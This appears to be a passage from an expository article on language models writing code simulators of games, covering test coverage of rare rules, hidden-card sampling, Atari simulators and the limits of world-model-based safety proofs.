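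The follow-up method uses this conflict to revise the filter. When two demonstrations clearly differ but their filtered states are identical, a program prompts GPT-4 for an unstated preference that could explain the difference, then builds a new filter that takes the preference into account. If GPT-4 rates several explanations about equally likely, the robot asks the user. This can repair the filter only if the demonstrations include a detour. If the user never had a laptop on the table, the demonstrations would not show that the filter was missing anything.

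### A simulator written from a rulebook

A language model can also supply a world model. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, distinguishes two ways to do this. The language model can predict the result of each action itself, or it can write a program once that then makes the predictions. The survey cites an experiment in which language models predicted single steps in structured text environments with about 99 per cent accuracy. If the errors were independent, a 50-step prediction would contain no errors only 61 per cent of the time. A program can repeat a mistake just as often, but people can read it and correct the faulty line.

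In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) used the second approach for board and card games. An agent first plays five games with random moves and records them. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the rules and the recordings and writes Python functions that list the legal moves, compute the next state and give the final result. Each recorded move becomes a test. When a test fails, Gemini receives the error message and revises the code, up to 500 times. The system keeps several versions and usually revises those that pass the most tests or have had few revisions.

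For tic-tac-toe, the central function looks like this in simplified form:

```python
def apply_action(state, action):        # action such as "x(0,2)"
    mark, row, col = action[0], int(action[2]), int(action[4])
    board = state["board"].copy()       # nine squares in one list
    board[3 * row + col] = mark
    over = has_winner(board) or None not in board
    other = "o" if mark == "x" else "x"
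    return {"board": board, "turn": None if over else other}
```

The action "x(0,2)" puts an x in square 3 × 0 + 2 = 2, the top right corner. The function then passes the turn to the other player unless someone has won or the board is full. It doesn't check whether the square is occupied, since a separate function lists the legal moves.

The agent chooses each move with Monte Carlo tree search. It plays 1,000 continuations in the simulator, trying moves more often if they have done well so far, and bases its choice on the results. The language model therefore has to get the rules right but doesn't have to play well.

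### Ten games, four of them new

The researchers invented four of their ten games so that Gemini could not have met them in training. The opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly and had the same rules and recordings. The accuracy figures come from 10,000 moves in separate games, where some players moved at random and others used tree search with the true rules. Each result covers 200 games.

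| Game | New? | Moves simulated correctly | Result for the code-based agent | Games Gemini forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | No | 100% | 5 wins, 195 draws | 0 |
| Connect Four | No | 100% | 200 wins | 3 |
| Backgammon | No | 99.9% | 200 wins | 200 |
| Tic-tac-toe, 6 × 6 board | Yes | 100% | 182 wins, 1 draw, 17 losses | 0 |
| Chess variant, 5 × 5 board | Yes | 100% | 200 wins | 189 |
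| Quadranto (a chase on a grid) | Yes | 100% | 166 wins, 8 draws, 26 losses | 16 |
| Hand of War (cards) | Yes | 98% | 68 wins, 14 draws, 118 losses | 16 |
| Bargaining | No | 98% | Average payoff 8.9, against 4.0 | About 1 |
| Leduc poker | No | 99.8% | Average gain of 0.8 units | 0 |
| Gin rummy | No | 75% | Average gain of 122 points | 199 |

Lehrach and colleagues conclude that their agent matched or beat Gemini in nine of the ten games. But many of the wins were forfeits, because Gemini tried an illegal move or failed to produce a move. In backgammon and the chess variant, the results mainly show that code keeps track of the legal moves better than a language model playing directly. Connect Four and the larger tic-tac-toe are better evidence that the agent played more strongly, because Gemini forfeited almost none of those games.

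Gin rummy has complicated scoring, and Gemini never wrote a correct simulator for it in 500 attempts. The agent won only because its opponent forfeited, and it lost slightly on average to a player that moved at random.

A second comparison replaced Gemini with an agent that ran the same search on the true rules. The two agents were about equal in Connect Four and the chess variant. In backgammon, the agent with the generated code lost 185 of 200 games, even though its code had simulated 99.9 per cent of moves correctly. The paper describes the two agents as similarly good in every game and doesn't discuss this result. The cause could be the few moves the code simulated incorrectly or another difference between the agents, such as how they handled the dice.

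### A missing rule that passed every test

In *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, Aguilar Martín (2026) aimed to show how nearly perfect code can lead to losing play. The study used the same 5 × 5 chess variant, in which a player wins by capturing the enemy general, but added a rule that if neither general has been captured after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. Without this rule, such a game would be a draw.

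The rule decides only about 2.5 per cent of random games, because random players usually lose a general early. It decides about half of the games between agents that plan with tree search, since they protect their generals for longer.

Suppose an agent has four pieces, its opponent has five, and ten moves remain. Ten quiet moves would lose the real game, but a simulator without the added rule treats the result as a draw, so the search does not favour riskier moves.

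To measure the effect of this one omission, Aguilar Martín wrote a simulator by hand that was correct except for the missing rule. An agent that planned with this simulator played against one that planned with the true rules. GPT-5.4 mini then wrote 20 simulators from a rulebook without the added rule and 20 from the complete rulebook. A simulator passed if it reproduced every move in about 40 random games. The scores below count a win as 1 and a draw as a half.

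| Simulator used for planning | Simulators that passed | Score against the true rules |
|---|---|---|
| True rules | – | 0.495 |
| Written by hand, one rule missing | – | 0.404 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 mini, complete rulebook | 20 of 20 | 0.471 |
| Written by GPT-5.4 mini, rule missing | 9 of 20 | 0.345 |

The added rule had not decided any of the test games for the nine simulators that passed. It had decided at least one test game in each of ten other cases, and all ten of those simulators failed. The test therefore works when the rule happens to decide one of its games. Measuring accuracy on the positions that the search visits would not have helped much, because the incomplete simulator was right about at least 98 per cent of them. Its few errors were mostly in positions that decide games.

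If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, N independent games all miss it with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. With c as the average loss of score when the rule is missing, the expected harm is

c · (1 − r)ᴺ

If the rule decides 2.53 per cent of random games (r = 0.0253), testing on 40 games (N = 40) has a 36 per cent chance of missing it. With c = 0.091, the expected harm is 0.033. Testing on 200 games would cut the chance of a miss to 0.6 per cent, but it would still have a 98 per cent chance of missing a rule that decides one random game in 10,000.

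Such rules may be uncommon. Aguilar Martín had to construct one that was both rare and important after trying six others. Each of the six that strongly affected planned games also decided at least 12 per cent of random games, so tests would easily detect its absence. The study shows that the gap can occur but does not estimate how often.

### Why examples did not teach the rule

The language models still didn't add the rule when Aguilar Martín showed them positions where their code failed, with up to 54 real examples of the rule in action. In a further test, the error messages showed the correct result beside the simulator's. All 12 simulators still lacked the rule, though the model had fixed nearly everything else in nine of them.

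When the rulebook stated the rule, GPT-5.4 mini coded it correctly on the first attempt. Aguilar Martín concludes that the models translate written rules into code and do not infer missing ones. In one run, Claude Sonnet mentioned the mismatched results in its written reasoning but kept the draw because it agreed with the rulebook. The rulebook was wrong in this case, though keeping the draw would have been sensible if the recordings had been unreliable.

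No learner could recover the rule from data alone if the data contains no example of it, because nothing in the data would favour a simulator that includes the rule. The failure to learn from examples that do appear has been observed only in particular models. Most of the runs used the GPT-5.4 family, with a few checks on other models, and Aguilar Martín allows that stronger models might succeed.

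### Hidden cards and Atari screens

In a card game, a planner also has to account for hidden cards. Lehrach and colleagues had Gemini write a second function that takes what one player has seen and done and returns a possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. A test replays that history in the simulator and checks that the player would have seen the same things. With a deck of one jack, one queen and one king, if the player holds the king, the function may deal the opponent the jack or the queen. The test shows that a history is possible, but not that the function returns it with the right probability.

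The researchers also tried a harder version, in which the recordings contained only one player's view. In bargaining, the second function reconstructed 67 per cent of new situations correctly, down from 100 per cent. In Hand of War, however, the agent's wins against Gemini rose from 68 to 95. The researchers suggest that Gemini could use a simpler description of the state because the tests no longer required it to match the recorded one.

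Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how badly tests of such a function can fail. Each player has a secret type, 0 or 1, and must make eight safe moves. The player's type determines which moves are safe, and a wrong move loses immediately. The players then guess each other's type, which they can work out from the moves they have seen. Two players who move at random both reach the final guess in one of every 2¹⁶ = 65,536 games on average.

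Aguilar Martín wrote a function that deduces the opponent's type correctly until the final guess, then reverses the deduction. The function made no errors in 8,156 checks across 2,000 random games, but the agent that used it lost all 1,200 of its games. Replacing one of the 2,000 random test games with a game between competent players exposed the error. This remedy requires a competent player that already has the true rules.

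Atari games add the problem of turning pictures into a state. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a simulator from recorded object positions and a short file describing the objects, the actions and the fixed layout of the screen. On Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game with ladders, ropes and a patrolling skull, the simulator predicted the player's position after eight frames to the exact pixel for 48.7 per cent of the actions chosen. An earlier method, PoE-World, did so for 0.3 per cent with the same planner.

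Planning with those predictions, a second language model completed five of the game's eight subgoals. A simulator can therefore be useful even when half its predictions are slightly wrong, although planning with one that passes every test can still fail. However, the program helped the planner by returning the real game to the last completed subgoal after a death or a long period without progress. A physical robot cannot be reset this way after a fall. The accuracy score also covers only the player's position, so it would not reflect an error in the skull's position.

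### What readable code can prove

Reading the code can reveal an omission that random tests miss. Aguilar Martín checked whether a simulator contained the added chess rule by looking in its code for the part that compares the players' pieces at the move limit. A reader who knows the rule can do this quickly, but someone who has only the incomplete rulebook would miss the omission because the code would match that rulebook perfectly.

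For small games, a program can check a generated simulator in every position that can occur. Aguilar Martín compared a generated tic-tac-toe simulator with a trusted one in all 5,478 such positions, covering 16,167 moves. The two simulators agreed on everything the search uses, which proves the generated one correct for that purpose. They disagreed in 880 finished positions, where the generated code still listed legal moves. This is harmless for a search that stops when the game ends, but a different program that reused the code might not stop there.

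Larger games have to be tested by sampling, and a valid statistical guarantee can be irrelevant to how an agent uses the code. If the code is fixed before testing and N random games reveal no error, then with 95 per cent confidence at most about 3/N of random games would reach one. For Beacon's 2,000 test games, that limit is 0.15 per cent. The limit holds, because only 0.0015 per cent of random games reach the faulty guess, but every game between competent players reaches it. If half of the test games had been between competent players and no error had appeared, the limit for such games would be about 0.3 per cent.

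Some safety proposals depend on world models of much larger systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of approaches with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Like the guarantee of the bouncing ball's shield, the proof is only as reliable as the world model. If the model were written as readable code, people could inspect its assumptions.

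The main objection is that nobody can show that a model of the real world is adequate. Aguilar Martín could detect the missing rule because the experiment included a complete copy of the true game. There is no such copy of a power grid or an economy. Tests on past data may also miss rare conditions that a capable AI system would bring about, just as random games missed the move limit.

One reply is that a safety proof only needs a model whose range of possible outcomes includes what will happen, not one that predicts it exactly. In the chess variant, a cautious modeller could allow the game to end in a win, a draw or a loss at the move limit. A plan that is safe under all three would also be safe under the missing rule. But the modeller would have to suspect that the ending was uncertain, and allowing for every conceivable surprise could leave no plan that the verifier can approve. A monitor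 could also switch to a simple backup controller when events contradict the model. That works if the first contradiction is minor, but in the chess variant the game is already lost by the time the monitor can detect one.
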